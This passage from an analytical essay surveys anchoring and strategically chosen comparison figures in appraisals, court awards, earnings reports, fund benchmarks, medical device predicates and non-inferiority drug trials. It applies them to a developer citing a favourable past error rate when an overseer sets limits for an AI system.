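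The records don't show how much of the 4.2 percent gap would remain if appraisers had no reason to please anyone. Some appraisers may sincerely believe that the contract price is right and interpret the evidence accordingly. But appraisers with an incentive to match the price also have to know it, which is why Eriksen and colleagues suggest withholding it.

Overseers may have similar incentives. A strict limit can bring appeals, delays and complaints from the developer, while people harmed by a lenient limit may never learn why their applications failed. If so, the 7 percent figure may raise the limit even without deceiving the overseer, because it provides a respectable reason for the easier decision.

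The appraisals also show that a small average shift in valuations can have a large effect on decisions. Valuations rose by only a few percent, but the share that reached the contract price doubled because so many were close to it. Similarly, if many AI systems have error rates just above a proposed limit, raising the limit slightly could allow most of them to pass.

### What a high listing price does to a real sale

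Genuine past prices can mislead people even when nobody has chosen them to persuade. The British Land Registry has published recent residential sales every month since March 2012, which gives sellers new evidence at known dates. Risteska's *Learning From Past Prices* uses these releases to show that sellers give old sales too much weight relative to newer evidence when they set their prices, although the old sales are accurate and relevant.

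*A Homeowner's Dilemma* (Bucchianeri and Minson, 2013) examined more than 14,000 home sales and compared listing prices with what similar homes would be expected to fetch. Listing an average home 10 to 20 percent too high raised its sale price by $117 to $163. The Journalist's Resource's *A homeowner's dilemma* gives this increase as 0.05 to 0.07 percent of the sale price, and reports that the sales took place in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania between 2005 and 2009. Those figures imply an average price of about $233,000. Overpricing such a home by 10 percent adds about $23,000 to the listing price, so even the higher estimate of $163 gives the listing price a weight of only 0.7 percent.

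This is far smaller than the 41 to 67 percent found in experiments with agents. For homes listed more than 20 percent above others in the neighborhood, the estimated effect was larger, at $373 to $513, but still small compared with the extra amount the seller asked for.

Sellers chose these listing prices themselves, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. An unusually attractive house may have both a high listing price and a high sale price for reasons missing from the data. Bucchianeri and Minson argue that such differences are unlikely to explain their result, but if they contributed to it, the true effect of the listing price would be even smaller.

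A sale price also reflects more than one person's estimate. Buyers spend their own money, can visit competing houses and know that sellers choose their asking prices. A high asking price may deter some of them from bidding, which weakens the seller's bargaining power. Anchoring could therefore substantially affect the remaining buyers but raise the final price very little. Bucchianeri and Minson found a stronger effect in areas with more foreclosures and seriously overdue mortgages, perhaps because buyers there were less sure what a house was worth.

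The result is a good reason not to apply an anchoring index of 41 or 67 percent to every numerical decision. It is less reassuring about overseers, who set limits without competing bidders or their own money at stake. The developer doesn't risk losing a sale by quoting a rate that is too high, and the overseer can't compare it with the rates of other developers' systems unless someone has published them.

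## Judges and jurors

A judge choosing a prison sentence or a juror awarding damages for pain has no correct figure to look up, and no market prices to compare it with, as a house buyer would have. An overseer who sets a limit has much the same problem. Many of the numbers that judges and jurors hear also come from someone who wants a particular outcome.

### Dice and forbidden evidence

The most famous legal experiment on anchoring used a number that carried no information about the case. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack gave German legal professionals a hypothetical criminal case. The participants rolled two dice, said whether the sentence should be higher or lower than the total, and then chose a sentence. Their sentences moved toward the total they had rolled.

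The experiments in that paper were small. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, list three, with 42, 39 and 52 participants. The effects were large, at 0.83, 0.71 and 0.80 standard deviations. Even the largest experiment had only about 26 people in each group, and its result is compatible with a true effect of about 0.2 to 1.4 standard deviations. Rachlinski and colleagues add that rolling dice before passing sentence is so strange that the participants may not have taken the task seriously.

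Judges also respond to numbers they are legally required to ignore. Rachlinski and colleagues describe one of their earlier experiments, in which judges set damages for a badly injured plaintiff after presiding over failed settlement talks. Compared with judges who heard no figure, those who learned that the plaintiff would have settled for $175,000 awarded less, and those who learned that the plaintiff would not take less than $10 million awarded more. The instructions reminded all the judges that a court may not use statements from settlement talks.

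In another experiment, bankruptcy judges had to set a new interest rate on a truck driver's loan. The Supreme Court had ruled that the original rate was irrelevant, but judges who knew it had been 21 percent set a higher rate than those who didn't.

In these hypothetical cases, both numbers were informative. A plaintiff's settlement demand is some evidence of what the claim is worth, and a lender may have charged 21 percent because the borrower was a poor risk. The judges broke a legal rule, but they didn't necessarily make worse estimates.

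### A threshold and a cap

A better test uses a number that is correct and legally important but is not evidence about the amount the judge has to decide. American federal courts can hear certain lawsuits only if more than $75,000 is at stake. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich used this threshold in an experiment with federal magistrate judges. A delivery truck had badly injured the plaintiff, the company admitted liability, and the judges had to set the damages. Half of them first ruled on the company's motion to dismiss the case as worth too little for a federal court.

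Nearly all of these judges denied the motion. They then awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among the judges who had not considered it. The $367,000 difference is 31 percent of the distance between the higher average and $75,000. The law had set the $75,000 figure, but the company chose to bring it up. The motion was frivolous and the judges had just rejected it, so it's hard to see why it should have lowered the award by almost a third, even if a judge could perhaps take it as a sign that the company believed the injuries were minor.

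Damage caps are similar, because a legal maximum shouldn't affect a case that is worth much less. Canada's Supreme Court capped awards for pain and suffering at $100,000 in 1978 and linked the cap to inflation. Rachlinski and colleagues gave 115 Canadian trial judges the case of a computer programmer with lasting neck pain and headaches after a road accident. The researchers expected awards of $30,000 to $50,000. Half of the judges also read a reminder of the current cap, which was between $332,236 and $367,160 depending on the year of the study.

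Canadian judges know that the cap exists and roughly how high it is, so the reminder gave them almost no new information, but it still raised the median award from $57,500 to $85,000. A version for 65 newly elected judges in New York used an invented cap of $750,000, and the median rose from $100,000 to $250,000. These shifts correspond to weights on the cap of about 10 and 23 percent. A 23 percent weight was enough to multiply the New York median by two and a half because the cap was so far above the median without it.

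The defendant gave the Canadian reminder in one year, the plaintiff gave it in another, and neither did in a third. The table shows the median awards, with the number of judges in brackets.

| Who mentioned the cap | Judges without the reminder | Judges with the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant | $45,000 (19) | $100,000 (26) |
| Nobody in particular | $55,000 (15) | $60,000 (16) |
| Plaintiff | $87,500 (14) | $97,500 (22) |

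Rachlinski and colleagues conclude that the reminder worked mainly when the defendant gave it. They suggest that judges discounted the plaintiff's reminder as self-interested but took the defendant's as a sign that the defendant feared a large award. If so, judges were applying a kind of selection discount. The table only weakly supports this, because awards after the two parties' reminders were almost the same ($100,000 and $97,500). The difference comes mostly from the groups that saw no reminder, whose awards differed even though they had read essentially the same case. Those groups had only 14 to 19 judges each, so chance could easily explain the difference.

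The cap probably changed which awards seemed large or small to the judges more than it changed how serious they thought the injury was. Rachlinski and colleagues think it made a small award look paltry. This is consistent with a study of mock jurors by Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein, cited by Bystranowski and colleagues, in which a higher demand from the plaintiff raised awards without making the injuries seem more severe. That study had only 11 to 14 people in each comparison. If that explanation is right, a legal ceiling on error rates could make an overseer more lenient even when considering a limit far below the ceiling.

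### Units and the order of cases

The unit in which judges state a sentence can change its length, even when nobody gives them a reference number. Rachlinski and colleagues gave judges at an American conference the same facts about a man who had stabbed another customer to death in a bar, and asked them to sentence him. The 71 judges who answered in years chose an average of 9.7 years, while the 60 who answered in months chose an average of 66.4 months, or 5.5 years. Some states use months for less serious crimes, so the unit might have suggested a shorter sentence, but the judges knew that manslaughter is serious and the difference seems too large for that explanation.

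An interested party can influence a judgment by choosing the units in which a number is stated. In an experiment by Bradley McAuliff and Brian Bornstein, a plaintiff's lawyer asked mock jurors for $175,000, for $7,300 a month over two years, or for $10 an hour over the same period. The requests came to about the same total, but the monthly one produced lower awards than the other two. Ten dollars an hour may have sounded like a low wage and $7,300 a month like a high salary. A developer could similarly choose between "4 percent" and "40 people in every thousand", though this experiment doesn't show which would sound more tolerable.

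The order of cases matters too. Rachlinski and colleagues asked American military, Arizona and Dutch judges to sentence two unrelated defendants on the same morning. One had committed manslaughter and the other a lesser crime, such as threatening someone with an unloaded gun. Half the judges sentenced the killer first. Assimilation would bring the two sentences closer, while contrast would push them apart.

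The order of the cases changed the sentences, which Rachlinski and colleagues count as anchoring. The sentence a judge has just imposed is a real number, but it has no bearing on what a different person deserves for a different crime. Court calendars usually determine that order, so nobody has selected the number to influence the judge. But a developer that submits several systems for approval may be able to decide which one the overseer considers first.

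### Do relevant numbers have more influence?

Bystranowski and colleagues combined 93 measured effects from 29 legal studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them legal professionals. Some studies compared people who saw a number with people who saw none, and others compared people who saw a high number with those who saw a low one. The researchers analysed the two designs separately. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

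| Effects included | Number against no number | High against low number |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| All, corrected for publication bias | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Irrelevant numbers | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Potentially relevant numbers | 0.57 | 1.08 |
| Relevant numbers | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Laypeople | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Legal professionals | 0.49 | 0.84 |

The correction estimates that 14 weak results are missing from each design because nobody published them, and it lowers the average effect by about a third. Such corrections work poorly when true effects differ a lot between studies, as they do here, so the corrected figures are rough. The search for studies ended in 2019.

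Professionals anchored slightly less than laypeople in both designs, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers counted law students as professionals, which could hide part of the benefit of experience. Still, the averages don't suggest that legal training nearly eliminates anchoring.

More surprisingly, relevant numbers had almost the same effect as irrelevant ones, at 0.59 against 0.52. People who weighed numbers by their reliability would move much further toward the relevant ones. Numbers counted as "relevant" if they were objectively informative or if the law required the decision-maker to consider them, such as awards in similar past cases, reliable expert opinions and damage caps. Figures from a party to the case were "potentially relevant". The "irrelevant" group contained meaningless numbers, awards in unrelated cases and anything the law excluded.

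This coding combines a number's legal status with its value as evidence. Damage caps are coded as relevant even though they aren't evidence of the harm. Confidential settlement offers are evidence of it but are coded as irrelevant. Five of the 12 relevant effects in the first column must have come from caps, which had an average effect of 0.99. The other seven came from numbers that were better evidence, and their average was presumably below 0.59. The 0.65 in the second column is based on only two effects.

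Experiments that vary relevance while keeping the numbers fixed are more useful, but few exist. In one by Andreas Glöckner and Birte Englich, the gap between judgments made after high and low numbers was 1.49 standard deviations when the number was relevant and 0.74 when it was irrelevant. Each comparison had 44 participants, so chance could explain even a difference that large. In another of their experiments, the irrelevant number had a slightly larger effect than the relevant ones. Valerie Reyna and colleagues found a larger gap for meaningful numbers (0.93) than for meaningless ones (0.54), again with 44 people in each comparison. People may well give relevant numbers more weight, but these studies can't establish how much more.

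### Awards in past cases

An award in an earlier case resembles the developer's 7 percent more than any other number in legal experiments does. It is a real outcome from a case of the same kind, and there are usually several such awards to choose from.

Rachlinski and colleagues tested how judges respond when a plaintiff mentions just one other plaintiff's award. In a hypothetical case, a supervisor had called an administrative assistant racial epithets in front of her coworkers, then fired her when she complained. She had quickly found another job, so the judges, who worked for government agencies, had to compensate her only for mental anguish. She said she had seen a similar plaintiff win damages on a "court TV show". When she gave no amount, the median award was $6,250. When she said the other plaintiff had received $415,300, the median was $50,000.

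The judges could not check whether the television case was real or comparable, and the person who mentioned it stood to gain. They seem to have discounted it heavily, since it raised the award by only 11 percent of the gap between the award given without it and $415,300. But $415,300 was so high that even this small weight multiplied the award by eight.

A court could instead give jurors several past awards from a neutral source. Judge Richard Posner recommended this for pain and suffering, noting that English courts do it routinely. Michael Saks and colleagues tested the idea in 1997 with mock jurors in personal injury cases. Some saw the range of past awards, some saw the range and the average, and others saw individual examples. All three formats made awards more consistent and had little or no effect on their size. The researchers had used pilot studies to make sure the past awards suited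 the case. A damage cap worked less well and sometimes made awards both larger and less consistent.

Critics of the proposal worry that a court could pick past cases that are not really comparable and skew every jury's award in the same direction. Bavli and Mozer (2019) tested this in *The Effects of Comparable-Case Guidance on Awards for Pain and Suffering* by giving some jurors past awards that were deliberately too low or too high.

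### A trial of deliberately biased guidance

For their main experiment, they recruited 5,458 American adults online and paid them 20 to 30 cents each. Half read about Emma, a young mother who was dying of cancer because a company had dumped waste in a river, and decided how much she should receive for pain and suffering. The others read about a carmaker that had hidden a defect in its airbags, and decided how much it should pay in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim.

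Two control groups, one for each case, received no past awards. The other 20 groups read that the judge had told them about awards in similar cases, which they could use or ignore. The information varied in three ways:

- **Format:** participants saw an average, a range or a list of five awards.
- **Spread:** the awards in a range or list were either close together or far apart.
- **Bias:** the awards centred either on the typical answer from a pilot study of 400 people or on a much lower figure.

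In Emma's case, the unbiased awards centred on $2 million and the biased ones on $1 million. In the carmaker case, they centred on $1 million and $100,000 respectively. Bavli and Mozer constructed all of these awards from the pilot answers rather than taking them from real cases, but participants had no reason to doubt them. Participants also believed that a neutral judge had supplied the awards, so they had no reason to discount them as selectively chosen.

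A second experiment, with 2,521 people, tested upward bias. Its biased lists centred on $6 million for Emma and $1.5 million for the carmaker, about three times the typical answers.

As the critics feared, sets biased toward low past awards led to lower awards than unbiased sets did in both trials, and sets biased toward high past awards led to higher ones. Unbiased sets left the median award unchanged, though they raised or lowered some other measures of award size. For example, the average award in the carmaker case fell because fewer people chose enormous sums. The share of people who awarded at least $50 million dropped from 5.2 percent without past awards to 0.9 percent with them.

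Past awards also usually made decisions more consistent. In the main trial, the effect was clear in the carmaker's case. In Emma's case, widely spread past awards sometimes increased the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, probably because the lists covered a wider range than the middle half of unguided answers. The second trial used narrower lists, and the gap shrank in both cases, whether or not the lists were biased.

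Past awards that were close together influenced people more than widely spread ones. This is sensible if a neutral judge picked the cases, because agreement between past juries is good evidence of what such a case is worth. But it also gives a party who can choose the cases a reason to pick several that are extreme and similar to each other. The developer in the running example can't do this truthfully, because only one of its five rates was high, but a developer with fifty earlier versions might be able to.

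### Why biased guidance counted as more accurate

Bavli and Mozer conclude that past awards made decisions more accurate, even when the awards were biased. In the main trial, this held for both cases and for every combination of format, spread and bias. In the second trial, accuracy improved in every comparison, although two improvements were not statistically significant.

They define accuracy by expected squared error, measured against a correct award. For the correct award, they use the typical award that people give without guidance. They don't claim that this figure is just, but chose it because it counts any shift that the past awards cause as an error, which makes their test harder to pass.

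The test was still fairly easy, because unguided awards varied so much. In the carmaker case, the correct award by this definition was $1 million, and the control group's mean squared error was 146 trillion squared dollars, equivalent to a typical miss of about $12 million. If every participant had copied the biased figure of $100,000, each award would have been $900,000 too low, but the mean squared error would have been only 0.81 trillion, a reduction of more than 99 percent. Even if everyone had copied a figure of $13 million, measured accuracy would have improved slightly.

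A few people were responsible for most of this error. Bavli and Mozer capped awards in the carmaker case at $50 million before analysing them. Thirteen of the 249 people in the control group had awarded at least that much, and they account for about 86 percent of the group's squared error. Squaring makes very large misses count for far more than moderate ones.

The conclusion doesn't depend entirely on those people, however. Bavli and Mozer repeated some of their main comparisons after capping awards at $5 million in the carmaker case and $10 million in Emma's. They also measured error by the average size of the miss, without squaring it. Biased past awards still improved accuracy. Unguided awards varied widely even without the extremes, and the middle half in the carmaker case ranged from $100,000 to $3 million.

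The limits overseers set are unlikely to vary that much, because error rates can't exceed 100 percent and few overseers would choose a limit fifty times the typical one. The less their judgments vary to begin with, the less a biased number can improve them by making them more consistent. In the earlier calculation, which assumed modest variation, the expected squared error was 60 percent higher when an overseer gave the largest of five rates a weight of one half than when the overseer ignored it.

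The direction of the bias also matters. Bavli and Mozer asked what happens if a court makes a mistake in choosing comparable cases. Such mistakes could favour plaintiffs in one trial and defendants in the next, so they might largely cancel out, whereas an interested party's choices consistently favour its own side. Suppose a manufacturer faces 100 lawsuits that each deserve $1 million, and can choose the past awards that every jury sees. If the juries then award between $400,000 and $800,000, averaging $600,000, each award may be closer to $1 million than most unguided awards would be. But the manufacturer pays $60 million in total instead of $100 million, and every plaintiff receives too little.

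Bavli and Mozer argue that an award's distance from the correct one matters equally whether it comes from bias or from random variation. This view is reasonable for a single case, especially for someone who would otherwise face an extremely unpredictable jury, but not for a hundred cases in which the same manufacturer chooses the awards that jurors see.

The proposal would also have both sides suggest comparable cases and the court choose the final set. A plaintiff who saw the manufacturer's list could point out the higher awards it had left out. An overseer may lack this safeguard, because usually nobody with an opposing interest sees a developer's list.

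### Real trials and real juries

Evidence from actual cases is harder to interpret, because the facts that lead someone to suggest a number also affect the decision. One study found that judges' sentences agreed with probation officers' recommendations in more than 80 percent of cases. The judges may have followed the recommendations, or both may have reacted in the same way to the same crime. Judges in Taiwan who set compensation for the unlawful use of land relied heavily on the amounts the parties proposed. The parties presumably knew something about the land, so some of this reliance was probably justified.

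Mistakes in paperwork provide a cleaner test. Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl studied sentencing in Maryland, where a form gives the judge a recommended sentence. People sometimes filled in the form wrongly, and the resulting errors in the recommendation influenced the sentences that judges imposed. These recommendations were false, like the altered listing prices that misled estate agents, and nobody had chosen them to persuade. Judges had good reason to trust the form, since a correct recommendation is relevant and the law expects them to consider it. The study therefore confirms that an official-looking number affects real sentences, but it doesn't prove that judges give correct recommendations too much weight.

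Jurors also deliberate in groups, unlike the participants in Bavli and Mozer's experiment. Deliberation moderates extreme figures only a little, if at all. Bavli and Mozer cite a study by Shari Diamond, Michael Saks and Stephan Landsman, in which the standard deviation of awards for pain and suffering was 179 percent of the average award for individual jurors and 146 percent for juries. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman found that deliberation made punitive awards less predictable than the median of the jurors' initial figures. In 27 percent of the cases where a jury awarded anything, its award was at least as high as the highest figure any juror had favoured before deliberating. Appointing a panel of overseers instead of one would therefore not necessarily make limits more consistent.

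Real juries may resist a number from an interested party better than experimental ones do. Diamond and colleagues (2011) analysed videotapes of actual jury deliberations and found signs that jurors reacted less favourably to plaintiffs' demands than mock jurors usually do. They concluded that earlier research had overstated the danger from such demands. But a plaintiff's demand is an obvious attempt to get money, and the defendant's lawyer is there to dispute it. Jurors may be less suspicious of an accurate figure from a past case, particularly if nobody tells them which other cases the lawyer could have mentioned.

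## Company reports and safety rules that let a party choose the comparison

Company earnings reports and fund prospectuses provide good evidence that interested parties look for reference figures that suit their purposes. Experiments with judges and jurors show only how such a figure can affect decisions.

A chosen comparator can affect a decision in two ways. It can bias the judgment of the person deciding, as the altered listing prices and slanted past awards did. It can also be a *binding comparator*, meaning that a rule makes it the standard, so it constrains even an unbiased person.

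Suppose a regulation lets an overseer refuse a new version of the benefits system only if it wrongly rejects a larger share of valid applications than an earlier version that the developer chooses. The developer chooses the version with the 7 percent rate. The overseer knows all five rates and considers any rate above 2 percent intolerable. If the new version wrongly rejects 6.9 percent of valid applications, the overseer still has to approve it.

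Investors can ignore the comparisons that companies and funds offer, so those comparisons can only work by influencing judgment. Medical device and drug regulations include binding comparators, and some AI safety rules also refer to other models.

### Choosing which past earnings to beat

Companies usually compare the earnings they announce with those from an earlier period. The earlier figure may include a one-off gain or loss, for example from selling a factory. The announcement is accurate whether or not the company mentions that gain or loss separately.

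Schrand and Walther (2000), in *Strategic Benchmarks in Earnings Announcements*, found that managers choose the comparison strategically and were more likely to mention an earlier gain from selling property, plant or equipment than an earlier loss. The table shows why, using two invented companies that had no one-off items this year.

| | Company with a past gain | Company with a past loss |
|---|---|---|
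| Last year's total earnings | $100 million | $100 million |
| Last year without the one-off item | $90 million | $110 million |
| This year's earnings | $95 million | $105 million |
| Change from last year's total | −5% | +5% |
| Change with the one-off item removed | +5.6% | −4.5% |

The first company mentions its past gain, so readers compare $95 million with $90 million and see growth. The second company doesn't mention its past loss, so readers compare $105 million with $100 million and also see growth. If both companies had mentioned the past gain or loss, or if neither had, one of them would have reported a fall.

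Only the second company misleads its readers. One-off items are a poor guide to how a business is doing, so comparing figures without them is usually better, and mentioning the gain is helpful. Someone who read each announcement on its own would find nothing wrong with the first and might not notice the omission in the second. The bias is easiest to see across many announcements, which is how Schrand and Walther found it.

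Managers were more likely to choose the comparison this way when it prevented a negative earnings surprise, so habit is an unlikely explanation. Schrand and Walther also found some evidence that investors judged current earnings against the comparison managers supplied. They found no sign that managers exploited the resulting mispricing of the shares before the full financial statements came out.

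These investors were in a better position than the overseer because the past loss was not a secret and investors know that managers want their results to look good. Milgrom's argument about what rational readers infer from missing data implies that the omission should have made them suspicious. Managers seem to have counted on people forgetting the loss.

Krische (2005) tested this explanation in *Investors' Evaluations of Strategic Prior-Period Benchmark Disclosures in Earnings Announcements*. The researcher, rather than a company with a stake in the result, varied the description of the past gain or loss. A clear description changed how investors used the earlier earnings when they evaluated the current ones. Krische concludes that the effect was probably unintentional and came from investors' limited memory of the earlier event. Stating the size of the past gain or loss in the new announcement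 helped them evaluate the company.

If forgetting is the problem, a reminder that includes the figure should help more than a warning about managers' motives. The same would be true for an overseer who had read about all five versions a year earlier and then received a report mentioning only one. But a reminder can't help an overseer who never knew about the other four.

### Funds that pick their own benchmark

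An investment fund usually chooses a benchmark index and names it in its prospectus, so that investors can compare the fund's returns with those of a broad group of shares or bonds. Sensoy (2009), in *Performance evaluation and self-designated benchmark indexes in the mutual fund industry*, found that almost a third of actively managed, diversified American share funds named an index that didn't match their investment style. For example, a fund that mainly buys shares in small companies might compare itself with an index of large ones. It would then beat its benchmark whenever small companies did better, even if its managers had no skill.

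Funds that did well against the index they had chosen attracted more money from investors, even after Sensoy controlled for performance measures that better captured each fund's style. The extra money seemed unlikely to be a rational response to good management.

A mismatch could be due to carelessness, since an unsuitable index makes a fund look worse in some years and better in others. Changes of benchmark are better evidence of strategy. Mullally and Rossi (2025) collected these changes by hand from prospectuses for *Moving the Goalposts?*. Under American rules, a fund that changes its index can also compare its past returns with the new index. A fund that returned 6 percent a year while its index returned 8 percent could switch to an index that returned 5 percent, and its record would change from two percentage points behind to one ahead.

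Mullally and Rossi found that funds tended to add indexes with low past returns and drop those with high ones. The added indexes also had lower returns in the periods that funds used for the comparison than in the periods before or after, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Loophole Lets Funds Mislead Investors on Performance* (2022). This pattern is what we would expect if funds chose indexes for their low past returns, whereas indexes chosen to suit a new investment strategy would have no particular reason to do badly in just those years.

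Over the next five years, the funds that changed benchmarks attracted extra money worth about 10 percent of their size. They also continued to earn less than similar funds, so this money would have earned more in those funds. The new benchmark may not have attracted all of it. Funds that had high fees, were sold through brokers or were losing investors were more likely to make these changes, and a struggling fund might also increase its marketing at the same time.

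A bond fund can make its returns look better by choosing a less risky index for comparison. In *Credit Where It's Not Due*, active bond funds beat their chosen indexes by 3 percent over 36 months, entirely because of which indexes they chose. The funds held riskier bonds than their indexes, and riskier bonds usually have higher returns. The same funds underperformed more suitable indexes.

Investors and competitors do seem to provide some discipline. Mismatched benchmarks have become less common over time, mostly because existing funds corrected them.

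Mullally and Rossi, in *How Mutual Funds Change Benchmarks to Manipulate Performance*, suggest requiring funds to compare past returns only with the index they cited when they earned them. Funds could still change their benchmark for future returns. The rule would work because nobody knows an index's future returns when choosing it. It would be less useful against the developer, who already knows that one version's rate was 7 percent, or against property appraisers, who choose comparable sales after learning the contract price.

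### Medical devices that need only match an earlier one

American regulators have much less freedom than investors to reject a comparison. Most new medical devices reach the market through a process called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, a device already legally on the market.

The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) sets out the test for comparing a new device with a predicate. The two must have the same intended use. They must also have the same technological characteristics, or the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate and its differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A predicate can be a device marketed before the system began on May 28, 1976, or one that the FDA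 has since found equivalent to another device.

The applicant proposes the predicate, and the FDA decides whether it is valid and whether the new device is equivalent to it. The FDA knows what else the applicant could have chosen, because its public database lists every device it has cleared this way. But under the legal test, a new device can still pass by matching a mediocre predicate, even if the FDA's reviewers know of several better ones.

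An applicant can't legally use a predicate that the FDA has removed from the market or that a judicial officer has found to be misbranded or adulterated. But most recalls are voluntary actions by manufacturers, so a device can remain a valid predicate after a recall for a design fault, although the FDA considers this less than ideal.

The best-known example of what can go wrong is a type of artificial hip with a metal ball and a metal socket. These hips needed replacing up to four times as often as the standard kind. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the predicates of one of them back through successive generations and found 95 different devices in its ancestry. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* points out that many predicates have never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and that some are no longer used because of poor clinical results.

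In a long chain, each device may differ from its predicate in a way that seems minor, but the differences can add up, so the last device may not be equivalent to the first. Manufacturers can also use several predicates for one device, for example by combining a feature of one with a feature of another. Each feature may then have a good record even though nobody has tested the combination in patients.

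The hip's history doesn't prove that its manufacturer deliberately picked weak predicates. Manufacturers may choose the device most like their own, which is the easiest way to demonstrate equivalence. If so, the chain could have grown to 95 devices without anyone trying to lower the standard.

Researchers have also looked for recalled devices among predicates. *The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval* traces the ancestry of 2,118 hip devices from 1976 to 2020 and uses FDA data to identify those that manufacturers had recalled. A recalled ancestor is a reason to look more closely at a newer device, which may no longer have the fault.

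High-risk devices generally need a separate kind of approval that requires direct evidence of safety, but recalls are common among them too. More than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the past decade had serious recalls, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*. Rita Redberg, senior author on the hip paper, told UCSF (2013) that even this approval process doesn't always involve randomized trials. Replacing the binding comparator with a direct assessment would therefore help only if the assessment were good.

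The FDA has tried to get manufacturers to choose better predicates. In 2018 it considered publishing a list of new devices whose predicates were more than ten years old, to encourage the use of newer ones. After public comments, it concluded that age was a poor guide. An old implant may have decades of safety data, while a recent software device may have better protection against hackers.

Its 2023 draft instead recommends four things to look for in a predicate:

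- the manufacturer used well-established methods to test it;
- it has continued to perform safely in use;
- it has no unresolved safety problems in its design or use;
- it has had no recall related to its design.

Under the draft, applicants should also explain how they applied these criteria and, if no predicate meets them all, describe how the new device deals with the known problems. These steps would make a poor choice easier to see, but the recommendations are not binding and don't change the legal test. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the document on a list of guidance "under construction", below two lists of priorities.

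### Drugs that may be slightly worse than the last one

Some drug trials apply the same idea more precisely. A *non-inferiority trial* tests whether a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. The investigators choose the existing treatment and set a margin, the largest loss of effectiveness they will accept. The new treatment passes if the trial's confidence interval rules out a loss that large.

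Such trials have good uses. Investigators often can't ethically give patients a placebo when an effective treatment exists, and a slightly less effective drug may be worth having if it is safer or easier to take. Regulators also limit the margin. They usually want the new drug to preserve at least half of the existing drug's advantage over a placebo, and any loss to be small enough for doctors to consider acceptable.

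The margins can still be wide. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined 174 trials. In the 112 that counted how many patients had a successful outcome, the existing treatment succeeded in 82 percent of patients on average, and the median margin was 10 percentage points. With those figures, a treatment that succeeded in 73 percent of patients would be within the margin.

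A larger problem can arise if the new treatment becomes the comparator in the next trial. Suppose an existing treatment fails in 1 percent of patients, and a rule allows each new treatment a failure rate 10 percent higher than the last one's. The first new treatment can fail in 1.1 percent of patients and the second in 1.21 percent. The sixth can fail in

1% × 1.1⁶ = 1.77%.

Among 100,000 patients, the sixth treatment would fail in about 1,770, compared with 1,000 for the original. Each treatment met the rule and no reviewer made a mistake, but a direct comparison would show that the sixth fails 77 percent more often. Researchers call this drift *bio-creep*.

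Wider tolerances compound much faster. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* describes trials of coronary stents and heart valves with relative margins above 1.5, which allow a new device to cause over 50 percent more bad outcomes than the old one. After two generations at a margin of exactly 1.5, the permitted rate of bad outcomes would be 2.25 times the original.

These figures are the most that such rules permit, and actual drift should usually be slower. Suppose a trial is large enough that a new drug exactly as good as the old one would pass 90 percent of the time. A drug that falls short by the full margin would pass 2.5 percent of the time, and one that falls short by half the margin would pass about 37 percent of the time. If six successive drugs each fell short by half the margin, the chance that all six would pass is about 1 in 400.

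This protection comes from the uncertainty in the trial, so it shrinks as measurement improves. A drug just inside the margin will nearly always pass in a very large trial, because the trial can show that the loss is within the limit. A rule that compares two precisely known error rates offers almost none of this protection.

### How often drift happens

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated trials to find which conditions produce drift. They considered how good the new drugs were, how investigators chose the comparator, and whether the comparator's effect changed between trials. Drift was rare unless that effect changed.

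An invented example shows why such a change matters. An antibiotic once cured 80 percent of patients, and 60 percent recovered on a placebo, so investigators set a margin of 10 points to preserve half of the antibiotic's benefit. Bacteria have since become resistant, and the antibiotic now cures 68 percent. If a new drug did nothing, 60 percent of patients would still recover. That is 8 points below the antibiotic, which is within the margin, so the drug would probably pass a large enough trial. The 80 percent figure is accurate for the earlier result, but it no longer describes how well the antibiotic works.

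Poorly run trials can also let worse treatments pass. When a trial is bad at distinguishing effective treatments from ineffective ones, the two groups' results look alike. *Through the looking glass* explains that this makes a new treatment likely to fail an ordinary trial, which has to show a difference, but likely to pass a non-inferiority trial. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10 percent of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of passing a drug that should fail can rise from 2.5 percent to 8 to 10 percent.

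Records of actual trials are fairly reassuring. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, found results for 63 of 74 completed trials in a public register. Using a register reduces the risk of counting only successful trials, which journals are more likely to publish. On average, the new treatments were slightly better than the existing ones, and they concluded that drift was "not imminent, at least on average".

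Gladstone and Vach's later paper estimated the probability that a treatment which passes is worse than the existing one. The median across the 174 trials was 56 percent, assuming that 69 percent of new treatments entering trials are worse. If only half are worse, the average probability falls to 36 percent. Gladstone and Vach accept that the second assumption may be more realistic, because two reviews of past trials had found an average difference close to zero between new and existing treatments. In that case, the treatments that pass would be slightly better than the existing ones on average, and effectiveness would not drift downward.

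They also found little sign that drug companies set more lenient margins, although a wide margin makes success easier and trials cheaper. The median probability was 56 percent whether or not a company sponsored the trial. Margins were stricter when the main outcome was death, and they seem to have become somewhat narrower since the 1990s, perhaps partly because of regulators' guidance. These results don't show whether companies choose weak treatments as comparators.

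An average across medicine can also hide drift in one field. The same probability was 40 percent in cancer trials and 63 percent in psychiatry and diabetes. In some fields, companies may also test many similar products only against one another, as with stents from different manufacturers.

### When applicants can choose any earlier product

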